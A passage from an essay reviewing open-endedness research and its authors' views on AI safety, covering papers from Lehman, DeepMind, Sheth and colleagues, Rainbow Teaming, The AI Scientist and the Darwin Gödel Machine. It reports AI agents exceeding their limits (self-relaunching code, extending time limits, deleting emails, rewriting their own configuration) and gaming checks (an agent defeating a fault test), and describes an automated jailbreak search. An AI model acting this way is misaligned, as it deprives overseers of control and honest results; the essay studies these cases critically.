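Stanley suspects that large language models have the same fault, and he says that testing their answers wouldn't reveal it. He expects it to limit their creativity, increase the resources they need for further learning and weaken their performance in unfamiliar situations. A safety researcher would probably add that a model could pass every test and still contain hidden associations that lead it to do something bizarre. Stanley comes close to this point when Rutt brings up image classifiers that fail after a tiny change to a picture. He agrees that the two problems are probably related, but he doesn't discuss harm.

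The evidence comes from networks with dozens to hundreds of connections, whereas a language model has billions. Stanley acknowledges this and says the extent of the problem in large models is unknown.

### Lehman on accidents

More than five years before Stanley's debate with Shapira, Lehman asked whether open-endedness needs its own kind of safety research. In June 2019, while working at Uber, he published *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019), a paper for researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. He took five kinds of accident from a well-known list by Dario Amodei and others and showed how each could arise when people evolve a robot to clean an office. For example, the robot might make new messes if it is rewarded for each one it clears up, or hide dirt under a rug if it is rewarded for pleasing someone who glances into the room.

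Unsafe exploration is the most relevant of the five to open-endedness. Even with a perfect scoring rule, a robot might have to break a vase before it learned that breaking vases is bad. Lehman wrote that a system could avoid this if it had an accurate model of everything that might go wrong, examples of every danger, or a human overseer who stepped in. All three require people to know a great deal or to keep watching, and he thought the problem might be impossible to solve without some human oversight. Stanley later proposed something similar for superintelligence, whereas Lehman was discussing an office robot.

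He also saw ways open-ended algorithms could help. Because they are good at producing variety, they could search for unusual situations in which another AI fails. Researchers had already used a single run of quality diversity to find many different images that fooled a vision network.

Near the end, Lehman asked whether algorithms that create without an explicit objective raise different safety concerns from ordinary machine learning. If they do, he wrote, the field's long-term safety plans may not apply to them, and somebody should draw up new ones. In 2025, Stanley said they do, and extended the point to every future superintelligence.

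Lehman was restrained about catastrophe in the paper, placing the problem of controlling AI more intelligent than people among the "more speculative concerns about the future". Clune, at the same company and in the same year, was writing about runaway AI and civilisation-ending harm. Lehman wanted to persuade practical researchers that safety belonged in their work, so his restraint may have been tactical.

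He then moved to OpenAI, where Qiu and Albrecht (2021), in *Joel Lehman, OpenAI*, listed his interests as open-endedness, reinforcement learning and AI safety.

### *Machine Love*

*Machine Love* (2023), Lehman's longest piece of writing on what AI might do to people, argues that social media and similar services give people what they want in the moment at the expense of what helps them live well. Its experiments simulate a person on a grid who has five needs, adapted from the psychologist Abraham Maslow: survival, safety, belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. Each useful square has one number for how attractive it is and another for how quickly it satisfies a need. The person deals with the most basic unmet need first and prefers the most attractive square they know of.

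In one version of the grid, attractive squares also satisfied needs quickly, and the person made progress. Lehman then added squares to represent social media, which were very attractive but satisfied the need for belonging slowly. The person spent so long on them that more basic needs returned before the person could attend to higher ones. When Lehman let an algorithm redesign the grid to hold the person's attention for as long as possible, wellbeing rose at first, then fell as the algorithm filled the grid with these squares.

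This result follows almost directly from how Lehman set up the simulation, as he more or less acknowledges. It shows how the harm could happen and doesn't measure how much harm real apps do. The mechanism is specification gaming of a measure that companies use.

Lehman's remedy was to have AI support people's growth, following four principles that the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm set out for love: care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. He didn't want machines to pretend to have feelings or to replace human relationships. In one test, a language model read a log of a simulated person's day and judged whether they were flourishing. It misjudged people who benefited from long hours online, but became much more accurate once it could ask them how they felt. A language model also played the people in these conversations, so the test needs to be repeated with real people, as Lehman says.

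Lehman discusses two risks, paternalism and manipulation. In another of his experiments, a model inferred from simulated diaries whether someone was anxious or distant in relationships. An app could use that knowledge to help its users or to exploit them. Lehman considered manipulation a very serious concern and opposed having a single system of this kind for everyone. Stanley and Clune read the paper before it was published, and Lehman thanks them for pointing out ethical problems.

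Lehman thought social media had already significantly damaged how people collectively work out what is true, and damage to a whole society counts as catastrophic risk in the broad sense. But he doesn't discuss extinction or AI that escapes human control. He mentions alignment research mainly as a source of useful methods, and as a project whose broader aim of human flourishing he shares.

He discussed the same interests in interviews. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, Clearer Thinking (2023) introduced an episode with him by asking what to do about the many humans who are "misaligned with humanity's own interests". Filan (2025) interviewed him at an alignment workshop for a podcast that usually covers preventing destruction by AI, but they discussed how AI could help people flourish and whether aligning AI with individuals is enough. *Machine Love* gives a reason to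 doubt that it is enough, since a service can give each user exactly what they choose and still leave them worse off.

Lehman has therefore written little about catastrophe on his own. In his two sole-author papers, he doesn't give a probability or a date, or ask governments to act. His strongest statements on the subject are in papers with Clune, most recently the August 2026 collection of anecdotes. By then he had joined Stanley's team as one of its first members. In a Lila Sciences profile published the following month, he says he sees no reason why algorithms can't be "genuinely prolifically creative", since a "simple brainless algorithm" produced human beings.

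## Tim Rocktäschel, Jakob Foerster and the London and Oxford groups

In May 2024, Clune and his co-authors wrote in *Science* that governments should be able to halt AI development. A month later, eight researchers at Google DeepMind in London, with Tim Rocktäschel as last author, published *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024). They argued that open-ended AI was nearly within reach and that no AI can surpass people in all areas without being open-ended.

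An AI that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks has to discover things no human has found, and existing human text won't contain all of them. Language models learn from fixed collections of such text, and good text may soon run short. So the AI would have to form ideas, test them against evidence and build on the results, as scientists do. Earlier open-ended programs were poor at picking out the new things people would care about. Hughes and colleagues thought foundation models could do this because they had learned from so much human writing, and that only a few steps might remain.

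This shows that superhuman AI would need a long run of discovery, but perhaps not an endless one, since an AI that overtook people and then stopped improving would still be superhuman.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of items, and an observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict item T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's average error. The system is novel if

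for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

and learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Their informal example is a student who follows the papers of a laboratory elsewhere. Suppose the student's errors, on an invented scale, are these:

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
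| First 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| First 9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors increase along each row because later papers are further from anything the student has seen, which makes the laboratory's work novel. They decrease down each column because reading more papers helps, so the work is also learnable. If both patterns continued forever, the laboratory would be open-ended for this student.

Hughes and colleagues classify television static as learnable but not novel. Nobody can guess the next dot, but a viewer gradually learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that the static has no more surprises. They consider a television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels unlearnable, because the old channels give no clue to the next one.

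Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is observing it. A program that keeps designing new aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse would learn nothing from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. By this definition, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was open-ended for human players, though only at Go. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on billions of variations of simple games, was open-ended for about a month, after which it showed few new abilities. Language models trained on fixed data are not open-ended under this definition.

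The definition of learnability requires that watching helps the observer predict, but it doesn't limit how wrong the observer may still be about the next item. In the table, a student who has read nine papers predicts paper 30 no better than a beginner predicts paper 10. The definition also lets observers choose which features to predict. A student can safely ignore a paper's font, but someone watching an AI might ignore the one feature that makes its product dangerous.

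### Safety as a minimum specification

Hughes and colleagues give the risks a section of their own, which they describe as an initial analysis. It covers five problems:

| Problem | Danger | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI makes and does | Inventions with harmful uses, or an AI that games its objective or learns the wrong goal | Methods that keep a learning agent from exploring dangerously or causing large side effects |
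| Whether people understand it | Its products become too complex for anyone to supervise | Automated tools for interpreting AI, and systems designed to teach their users |
| Whether people can steer it | It may have no clear objective to adjust, and it is unpredictable by design | People who guide the search, and a system that alerts them to unexpected products |
| Whether society can adapt | Feedback loops cause sudden crises, like a flash crash in a stock market | Decision-makers who are ready to change the rules quickly |
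| How the parts interact | Parts that are safe separately combine badly, and progress may stop | Monitoring and rapid, coordinated responses |

Human extinction isn't among the dangers, although Hughes and colleagues partly modelled their list on a 2020 research agenda about human existential safety.

They write that a powerful open-ended system with these problems is "not one we should be striving to build", and they call solving the problems a minimum specification. Clune's 2019 safety section set no such condition. But theirs applies to the finished system, and researchers often discover a problem only after building the system. They don't say who should judge whether a system meets the specification, or what anyone should do while the problems remain unsolved. They don't recommend a delay in response to any of the risks, and they write in the conclusion that there has "never been a more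 exciting time to build such systems".

Much of their optimism comes from the idea that safety and usefulness go together. Discoveries that nobody can follow are of little use, and a system that produces them is no longer learnable, so by definition it is no longer open-ended for people. But the system can keep running even when it no longer meets that definition. Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman AI might still count as open-ended by its own judgement after people could no longer follow its discoveries. A company could also make money from discoveries it didn't understand, which would give it a reason to keep the system running.

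They want safety measures that improve with each failure, to deal with dangers that nobody can foresee. Aviation works roughly like this, because investigators study every crash and manufacturers fix what went wrong. But this approach requires enough people to survive each failure and learn from it, so it would not help with the danger the consensus paper warned of, a loss of control that people might be unable to reverse.

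Clune had presented open-ended search as the more dangerous route to general AI. Hughes and colleagues treat it as unavoidable, but they also think it can help manage superhuman AI, which they expect to require a stream of new solutions. Because their text is co-authored, it can't show whether Rocktäschel had ever agreed with Clune.

### The reply of 2025

Sheth and colleagues accepted this definition in their 2025 paper but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. In *Position*, the version they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, they complain that earlier work had only "briefly raised safety concerns", citing the DeepMind paper and the 2020 paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman as examples. The complaint is reasonable about the DeepMind paper, which gives safety one of its five sections, but unfair to the 2020 paper, which is entirely about safety. Sheth and colleagues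 thank Lehman for discussing their paper with them.

Their main argument is about safety certificates. An inspector might approve a system because the products expected from it so far seem harmless enough. Later products may be much more harmful, and the inspector's old knowledge becomes a worse guide to them as the system moves on. The inspector is then like the student if he had stopped after nine papers. A student who kept reading would do better, so the argument counts against testing a system only once, but not against supervising it continuously. It also doesn't show that the system will cause harm, because the system could keep surprising people with harmless things.

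Sheth and colleagues add several other risks. A small change early on can send an open-ended system down a completely different path, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure. Agents that are harmless on their own may behave badly together. People could get used to the system's output and gradually change their values to suit it. Courts might struggle to hold a developer responsible for behaviour that nobody designed.

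The 2026 version includes two incidents with agents built on OpenClaw, a software framework. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Such incidents can happen with any agent that runs for a long time and can edit its own instructions, even if it isn't open-ended in the formal sense, so the warning is more pressing but less specific to this field.

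The group proposes monitoring in layers, where a program that uses few resources checks every output and passes doubtful ones to reviewers that use more. It also suggests using a second open-ended AI to anticipate harmful outputs before the first AI produces them. The second AI would also become harder to predict, so somebody would have to supervise it.

The group also proposes limiting what the system may explore or how complex its products may become, and says a system can remain open-ended within such limits. This is doubtful if the limits are fixed, since AdA ran short of new abilities partly because its range of games was too narrow. The group would let people adjust the complexity limit over time, but each time people raised it, they would have to decide whether the next range of products was safe.

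The group also wants governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and companies to assess catastrophic risks with outsiders. Its demands about timing are inconsistent. The title of the 2026 version says that safety must come before deployment, but its position statement says that researchers must address the risks "before further development". Only the first would let laboratories keep building open-ended systems for now.

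### A grid of attacks

One of the group's suggestions was already in use. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used quality diversity to automate red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Rocktäschel and Jakob Foerster were among the co-authors, who worked at Meta, University College London and Oxford.

Rainbow Teaming applies MAP-Elites, the grid algorithm that Clune co-invented, to language model prompts. The grid pairs ten categories of harm, such as fraud, with ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the hundred squares holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. In each round, the program takes a prompt from one square and picks another square to improve, favouring those that still lack a strong prompt. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new square, and the model under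 test answers it. A language model acting as judge then compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in that square, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 rated the models' answers unsafe for about 92% of the prompts used on two of Meta's Llama models and 98% of those used on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program did less well when the researchers made it write every prompt from scratch, so attacks in one category had been stepping stones to attacks in others. About half of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on another.

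These success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful requests. One automatic classifier counted 66 successes, and a classifier designed for that set of requests counted 8. Getting an answer that looks unsafe seems much easier than getting the exact help an attacker wants.

The researchers then trained one of the Llama models to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. Its rate of unsafe answers to 300 other prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. When they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts drew unsafe answers, a more realistic figure than 0.3% because real attackers also adapt.

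Rainbow Teaming is useful safety work, but it is better described as a new use for an existing tool than as a sign that its authors' views had changed. Lehman had suggested in 2019 that quality diversity could find another AI's failures. Samvelyan and colleagues also used their grid to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, and they present the method as a step towards "continuous, open-ended self-improvement" of language models with little human involvement. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) places Rainbow Teaming within research on making agents robust. The method looks for harmful answers to people's requests, which are a different kind of failure from an AI escaping human control.

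### Foerster and open models

A year after signing the extinction statement, Foerster was the last of 25 authors on a paper defending open-source generative AI, meaning models that anyone may download, study and modify. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ask governments to regulate improper use of these models but not their development. They propose that developers follow voluntary good practice and be liable for misuse only if they encouraged it.

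Eiras and colleagues extend this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They think that if AGI arrives before anyone knows how to align it, nobody could contain it, whether or not its makers had published it. They argue that openness makes this less likely because more scientists could work on alignment and warn of failures early.

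Eiras and colleagues think that if researchers solve alignment first, the main danger will come from whoever owns the AGI, because sole control of an obedient AGI would give a company or government unprecedented power. They would prefer regulators, companies and consumers each to have an AGI, so that each could keep the others in check.

The worry about concentrated power is serious, but free copies of a model wouldn't remove it. Running a very capable model takes a lot of computing power, so a company with its own data centres would still have a great advantage over a consumer with the same model. Wide distribution would also give the model to people who would use it to cause mass harm, some of whom wouldn't care who was keeping them in check.

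Eiras and colleagues replied that the hard part of making a biological or nuclear weapon is getting the materials and equipment, which governments already control. They were also relaxed about cyberattacks because they saw no evidence that AI could discover unknown software flaws. They allowed that progress might change this, and AI now finds such flaws in large numbers. They also conceded that developers can't repair a model once people have downloaded it. That makes a wrong decision to publish much harder to correct than a wrong decision to wait.

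The paper also says existential risk has taken up "a disproportionate mind-share" of the public debate on AI safety, although Foerster's signature had helped draw attention to that risk a year earlier. He may not share this view, since a disclaimer says that not every author agrees with every view in the paper. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), a shorter conference version, limits its argument to the near and medium term. Co-authorship is an uncertain guide to a person's views. Trevor Darrell, for example, is an author of both the long version and the consensus paper published in *Science* the same month, which calls for governments to control access to the most dangerous future models.

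Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Deep RL and the future of AI*, asked Foerster how he ensures that his laboratory's methods are safe. He replied that the lab would publish everything, so that those defending computer systems could see what attackers might use. "This is the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term," he said, explaining that he meant drawing on the collective intelligence of many scientists. He added that he was "not a big fan of the accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies".

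He wasn't discussing the extinction statement, but his answer is compatible with it because the statement doesn't specify a remedy. His remedy is to let everyone see and study the technology. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies will control AI could sign the statement and oppose secrecy for the same reason, while a signatory more worried about people misusing downloaded models would want to restrict access.

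Foerster's interest in safety goes beyond the question of open models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits him with developing zero-shot coordination, in which agents must cooperate with partners they have never trained with, and calls it a step towards safe cooperation between people and AI (*Jakob Foerster*). He, Bengio, Krueger and others co-wrote a 2024 survey of unsolved problems in aligning language models. Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025) covers AI that pursues the wrong goal as well as his support for open-source development.

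He also told Cashin-Garbutt that his laboratory's algorithms could solve only the tasks they were trained on, unlike "extremely powerful, open-ended generative AI systems", which he said had safety concerns of their own. This reassurance doesn't cover his work at Meta, which he had rejoined part-time in September 2024. He wanted his team there to "leapfrog" the closed companies with new approaches to generalist intelligence. If the team succeeded and published its methods, the closed companies could use them too, and everyone would be working with more powerful AI.

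### Different responses to automated research

In the same interview, Foerster looked forward to AI that helps automate science. He thought the next breakthrough in machine learning might come from neuroscience, and that a machine-learning system might implement it instead of a person like him. "Ultimately most revolutions in the world come from closing the loop," he said. He had already co-written a paper on the AI Scientist, a system meant to do machine-learning research by itself.

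Hughes and Schaul, who co-wrote the DeepMind position paper, were more cautious by July 2026, when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the appeal for the means to slow automated AI research. In 2024 Hughes and his co-authors had asked decision-makers to adapt quickly to whatever open-ended AI produced. Two years later he also favoured slower progress, to give people more time. His recommendations had changed, but this doesn't show whether he thought catastrophe had become more likely.

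Rocktäschel, by contrast, co-founded Recursive to build AI that improves itself. The best evidence of his views on safety is still the section he wrote with Hughes, Schaul and five others, which is compatible with either choice. In it, he and his co-authors ask researchers to solve the safety problems while building the system, but don't say what researchers should do if the building goes faster than the safety work.

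## Systems that automate AI research, 2023 to 2025

In 2019, Jeff Clune's own small example of an AI-generating algorithm was POET, which trained simulated robots on obstacle courses. By 2025, two years after he signed the extinction statement, he and his collaborators had built one program that writes machine-learning papers and another that rewrites its own code. Both are part of his 2019 plan to automate the design of an AI's architecture, learning algorithm and the environments it learns in.

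Clune had presented AI-generating algorithms as an alternative to the mainstream way of building AI, but his later systems run on foundation models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which came out of that mainstream. The foundation models made these systems far more capable than POET and gave them a rough way to estimate what people find worthwhile, which earlier open-ended programs lacked.

### Choosing what is worth learning

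An agent that can practise anything will waste most of its time, because many tasks are too hard for it and countless others are learnable but pointless, such as putting the same silverware in slightly different places. Formulas for novelty don't solve this, because an agent can satisfy them with trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Clune and Kenneth Stanley, proposed asking a language model which tasks are interesting, since it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about what is interesting and what is dull.

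OMNI chooses tasks in two stages. It first measures how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing, and favours tasks where it is changing faster. A language model then picks the tasks a person would find interesting, and the program cuts the weight of the others to a thousandth. The researchers tried this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 useful tasks, 90 dull repetitions of them (such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one) and 1,023 tasks the agent could never complete. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the useful ones. Measuring progress alone raised this to 9, and adding the language model raised it to 14.

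The Crafter result mainly shows that a language model can recognise repetition, because the researchers had decided in advance that repetition was dull. *OMNI* also includes a harder test in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4 had to invent the tasks. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when it used the progress measure and randomly generated tasks. In *OMNI*'s successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model also writes the code for entire new environments.

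Zhang and colleagues begin their introduction by saying that more powerful AI would bring tremendous gains if people can solve the "real, significant challenges" of safety and existential risk. The main text has no safety section. They do warn that any model of interestingness will develop faults once an algorithm optimises against it, and suggest correcting the model with more human feedback, but they are concerned there about dull tasks, not harmful ones.

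*OMNI* first appeared in June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, so most of the work must have been done before Clune signed. The opening condition may have been added after June, because the version that contains it cites papers from October 2023. *OMNI* is therefore better evidence of where the programme stood in 2023 than of how the warnings affected it.

### Agents that design other agents

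A language model becomes an agent when programmers wrap it in code that lets it plan, use tools, check its answers and try again. People usually design this code, but in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used another agent to design it. Their program prompts GPT-4 to write a new agent, tests it, and stores the code and score in an archive. GPT-4 then reads the archive and tries to write an agent that is interestingly different. After 30 rounds, the best agent for mathematics solved 53.4% of the test problems, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven hand-designed agents. On graduate-level science questions the lead was only three percentage points, within the margin of error, probably because no arrangement of prompts can supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

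The researchers ran all the generated code in containers, which are sealed-off environments on a computer. They inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour and put warnings in the code they released. They thought the models they used were very unlikely to produce overtly malicious code, but said the code could still cause damage accidentally.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of research might bring general AI sooner. They say the broader question of whether to advance AI's capabilities is beyond the scope of their paper, but argue that publishing was "net beneficial". One reason they give is that the research community ought to know that anyone who can pay to query a language model can build such a system without expensive hardware. They add that agents written in readable code are easier to audit, and that self-improving AI appears inevitable. Clune had already made the arguments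 about informing society and inevitability in 2019.

If the method is that easy, keeping it secret would have protected little, but publishing the code saved others the small effort of working it out. The low hardware requirement also exposes a gap in the remedies Clune had endorsed in *Science* three months earlier. Officials who monitor supercomputers wouldn't notice somebody running this program, although they could still regulate the company that supplies the language model.

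### The AI Scientist

Also in August 2024, Clune, Jakob Foerster and researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released a program meant to do machine-learning research from start to finish, described in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers give the program a small working experiment to start from. It proposes ideas and searches the literature to discard those that aren't new. For the remaining ideas, it edits the experiment's code, runs it, plots the results and writes a paper, which a language model reviews. Each paper cost less than $15. Papers written with the best model received average scores between 3.4 and 4.1 from the automated reviewer, where 6 meant a weak acceptance, so most were far from publishable at a leading conference. The researchers advised readers not to take the papers' findings at face value.

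They also reported "minimal direct sandboxing" in the program, meaning that little in the code limited what it could do. In one run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the copies multiplied until a person stepped in. In another it saved its work after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues, who retold this last episode in 2026, called the setting a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the original account.

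Lu and colleagues sensibly recommended that others run the program in a container, with restricted internet access and limited storage, but they released the code and left users to set up these safeguards themselves.

Besides runaway code, their discussion of misuse covers a future version with access to a robotic biology laboratory. In their example, people ask it to find interesting new materials and it creates a dangerous virus before anyone can intervene. They conclude that researchers must "immediately prioritize" learning how to align such systems. A few paragraphs later, they say they aim to use the same process to produce self-improving AI with open models. They attach no condition to that plan, though they say robotic experiments should go ahead only if people can do them safely.

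In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) changed the program so that it could move to a new topic without a person first writing code for a starting experiment. They also let it explore several lines of experiment at once. To test it, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One, which reported that a training method had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

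This was a first, though a modest one. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, without changing them. Choosing which ideas deserve more work is a large part of research, so people did some of the research here, although the team is right that the program would have produced the same papers without this selection, among others and at greater cost.

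The precautions for this test mostly concerned fairness to other scientists. An ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it, the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers consented, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper because the field had no agreed rules for publishing such work. Lu and colleagues list dangerous experiments among the risks, along with overwhelmed reviewers and lost jobs.

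Clune was mainly enthusiastic when the work appeared in *Nature*. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he looks forward to communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries in "an open-ended process of endless scientific discovery". University announcements are meant to be enthusiastic, so this one is weak evidence of how worried he was, but it does show that he still wanted the open-ended version of automated research, which in 2019 he had called a runaway process.

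### One model examining another

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, February 2025) describes the system closest to safety research, which uses one language model to find out what another can do. The first model, called the scientist, invents a task and writes the instructions and a way of marking the answers. The second model attempts the task, and the program keeps it if it is interestingly different from earlier ones. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks kept so far before inventing the next.

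With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about ten cents each. In one of the surprising failures, GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", and it did only the first two. Finding such failures is close to one of the proposals in the consensus paper, earlier detection of abilities and faults that nobody had thought to test. Samvelyan and colleagues had used a similar archive in Rainbow Teaming to collect attacks on a model, but people had chosen its categories.

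Lu and colleagues checked the results with a survey. People considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and their grades largely matched the automated judge's, except on tasks they rated very difficult. This exception matters because tasks that test for abilities dangerous enough to worry a regulator are likely to be difficult.

One of the successes in the paper, given as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning, shows how marking can go wrong. The task describes an object from the front and the side. On a natural reading, the front view makes it seven units tall and the side view makes it five. GPT-4o described a pyramid with its tip three units above its base but a total height of five.

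The researchers ran the generated code in containers, told the scientist model not to use the internet or the computer's files, and found no attempts to do so when they searched the code. They recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests, not a replacement. They also suggest that models might improve themselves by training on tasks they invent. A list of a model's weaknesses is useful for deciding whether to release it and for building a stronger one.

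### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof and tested each change instead, as evolution does. Their program works like this:

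1. Start an archive with one simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.
2. Pick a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. Have the parent read the logs of its own test attempts and propose one improvement to itself.
4. Have the parent write that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
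5. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Keep the new agent if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Then return to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a good engineer might make. For example, the first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but a descendant gained a tool that replaces a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a problem and chose the best.

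Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller sample than the 30.7% above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes, so the editor never improves | 39.0% | 28.0% |
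| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the program barely improved, because one bad change spoiled everything that came after. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The stepping-stone argument from the maze experiments thus also held for software that people might want.

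Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent is also better at improving itself, contributed less. When the original agent made all the changes, the program still achieved about 60% of the full gain, but its progress in that setup levelled off early, so the difference might grow in a longer run.

The improvements also carried over to other models, though unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one percentage point each.

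The Darwin Gödel Machine is an early and limited case of recursive self-improvement. In the terms of Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, it is bounded self-refinement, because it improves against a fixed outside test. It rewrites the code around a language model but not the model itself, and it can't change the rules for choosing which versions to modify and which new ones to keep. Its developers fixed those rules because their computing budget was limited, not as a safety measure, and they describe letting the program rewrite them as promising future work. They also hope that later versions will retrain the underlying model.

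#### Its safety discussion

Zhang and colleagues warn that a program that keeps whatever raises a test score could amplify a fault over many generations, and that its code could become too complicated for people to oversee. They ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and restricted network access, confined changes to the agent's own code, and didn't use the resulting agents for real work. They monitored the changes and recorded each agent's ancestry so they could trace and undo problems. No person had to approve a change before the next generation built on it. They found no malicious behaviour, but in a side experiment one agent got a perfect score by defeating the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

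They say they are confident that their work "was never unsafe", but that "scaled up versions of it could be". They give two reasons for thinking it was safe, the sandbox and the limitations of language models at the time, which is more of an argument than Clune gave in 2019. The second reason gets weaker with every new model, and the jump to 59.5% shows how easily someone can put a new model into an old agent.

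### Five systems compared

The table covers prominent systems from one line of work, not everything Clune and his collaborators published. A system serves a pillar of the 2019 programme if it automates the design of what that pillar covers. Hu and colleagues classified their own system this way, and the other rows are classified by the same test. The last column is based on each paper's abstract. "Yes" would mean that the system's main purpose is to find or reduce harm, "partly" means that this is one of its stated purposes, and "no" means that safety appears only as a condition or a precaution.

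| System | Aim | Pillar served | Precautions | Safety the main purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI, 2023 | Choose tasks worth learning | Environments | None described in the main text | No |
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems, 2024 | Invent better agents | Architecture and learning algorithm | Containers, inspection by hand, warnings to users | No |
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | Carry out machine-learning research | Architecture and learning algorithm | Time limits but little sandboxing, later an ethics review and the withdrawal of papers | No |
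| Automated Capability Discovery, 2025 | Find out what a model can and can't do | Environments, if models train on the tasks | Containers, no internet access, checks of the generated code | Partly |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Build a coding agent that improves itself | Architecture | Sandbox, time limits, monitoring, a record of every change | No |

### What changed in the laboratory

The simplest reading is that the research programme went on as planned and its papers included more text about safety. Four of the five systems are direct attempts at the goals of 2019, and the fifth could help achieve them. The growth in safety text is modest. The safety discussions in the main text of the papers on The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine are about 500 words each, a third of what Clune wrote in 2019. The researchers don't say in any of the safety discussions what result would make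 them stop.

The precautions also address a smaller danger than the one Clune warned about. A container protects the researchers' computers from a program that misbehaves during an experiment. It doesn't stop a stranger from downloading the code and running it without a container, or address the effects on society if the method eventually works as well as its inventors hope. Still, these programs were weak, and the strictest measures in the consensus paper were for much more capable AI, so continuing small experiments didn't contradict what Clune had signed.

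A more favourable reading, roughly the researchers' own, is that if somebody is going to automate AI research, it's better for people who worry about the risks to do it early, on a small scale and in public. A company working in secret might never have mentioned that its program tried to extend its own time limit. These researchers published that failure along with the code, so others could study it while the consequences were a full disk and some wasted computing time. The Darwin Gödel Machine also made its gains inside a sandbox, which showed that ordinary safeguards needn't hinder such work.

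Some evidence supports the claim that others would have done the work anyway. Zhang and colleagues point to a self-improving coding agent that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison developed independently at about the same time. If Clune's group had not done the work, others would still have built a program that edits its own code, although perhaps without the archive that made the biggest difference.

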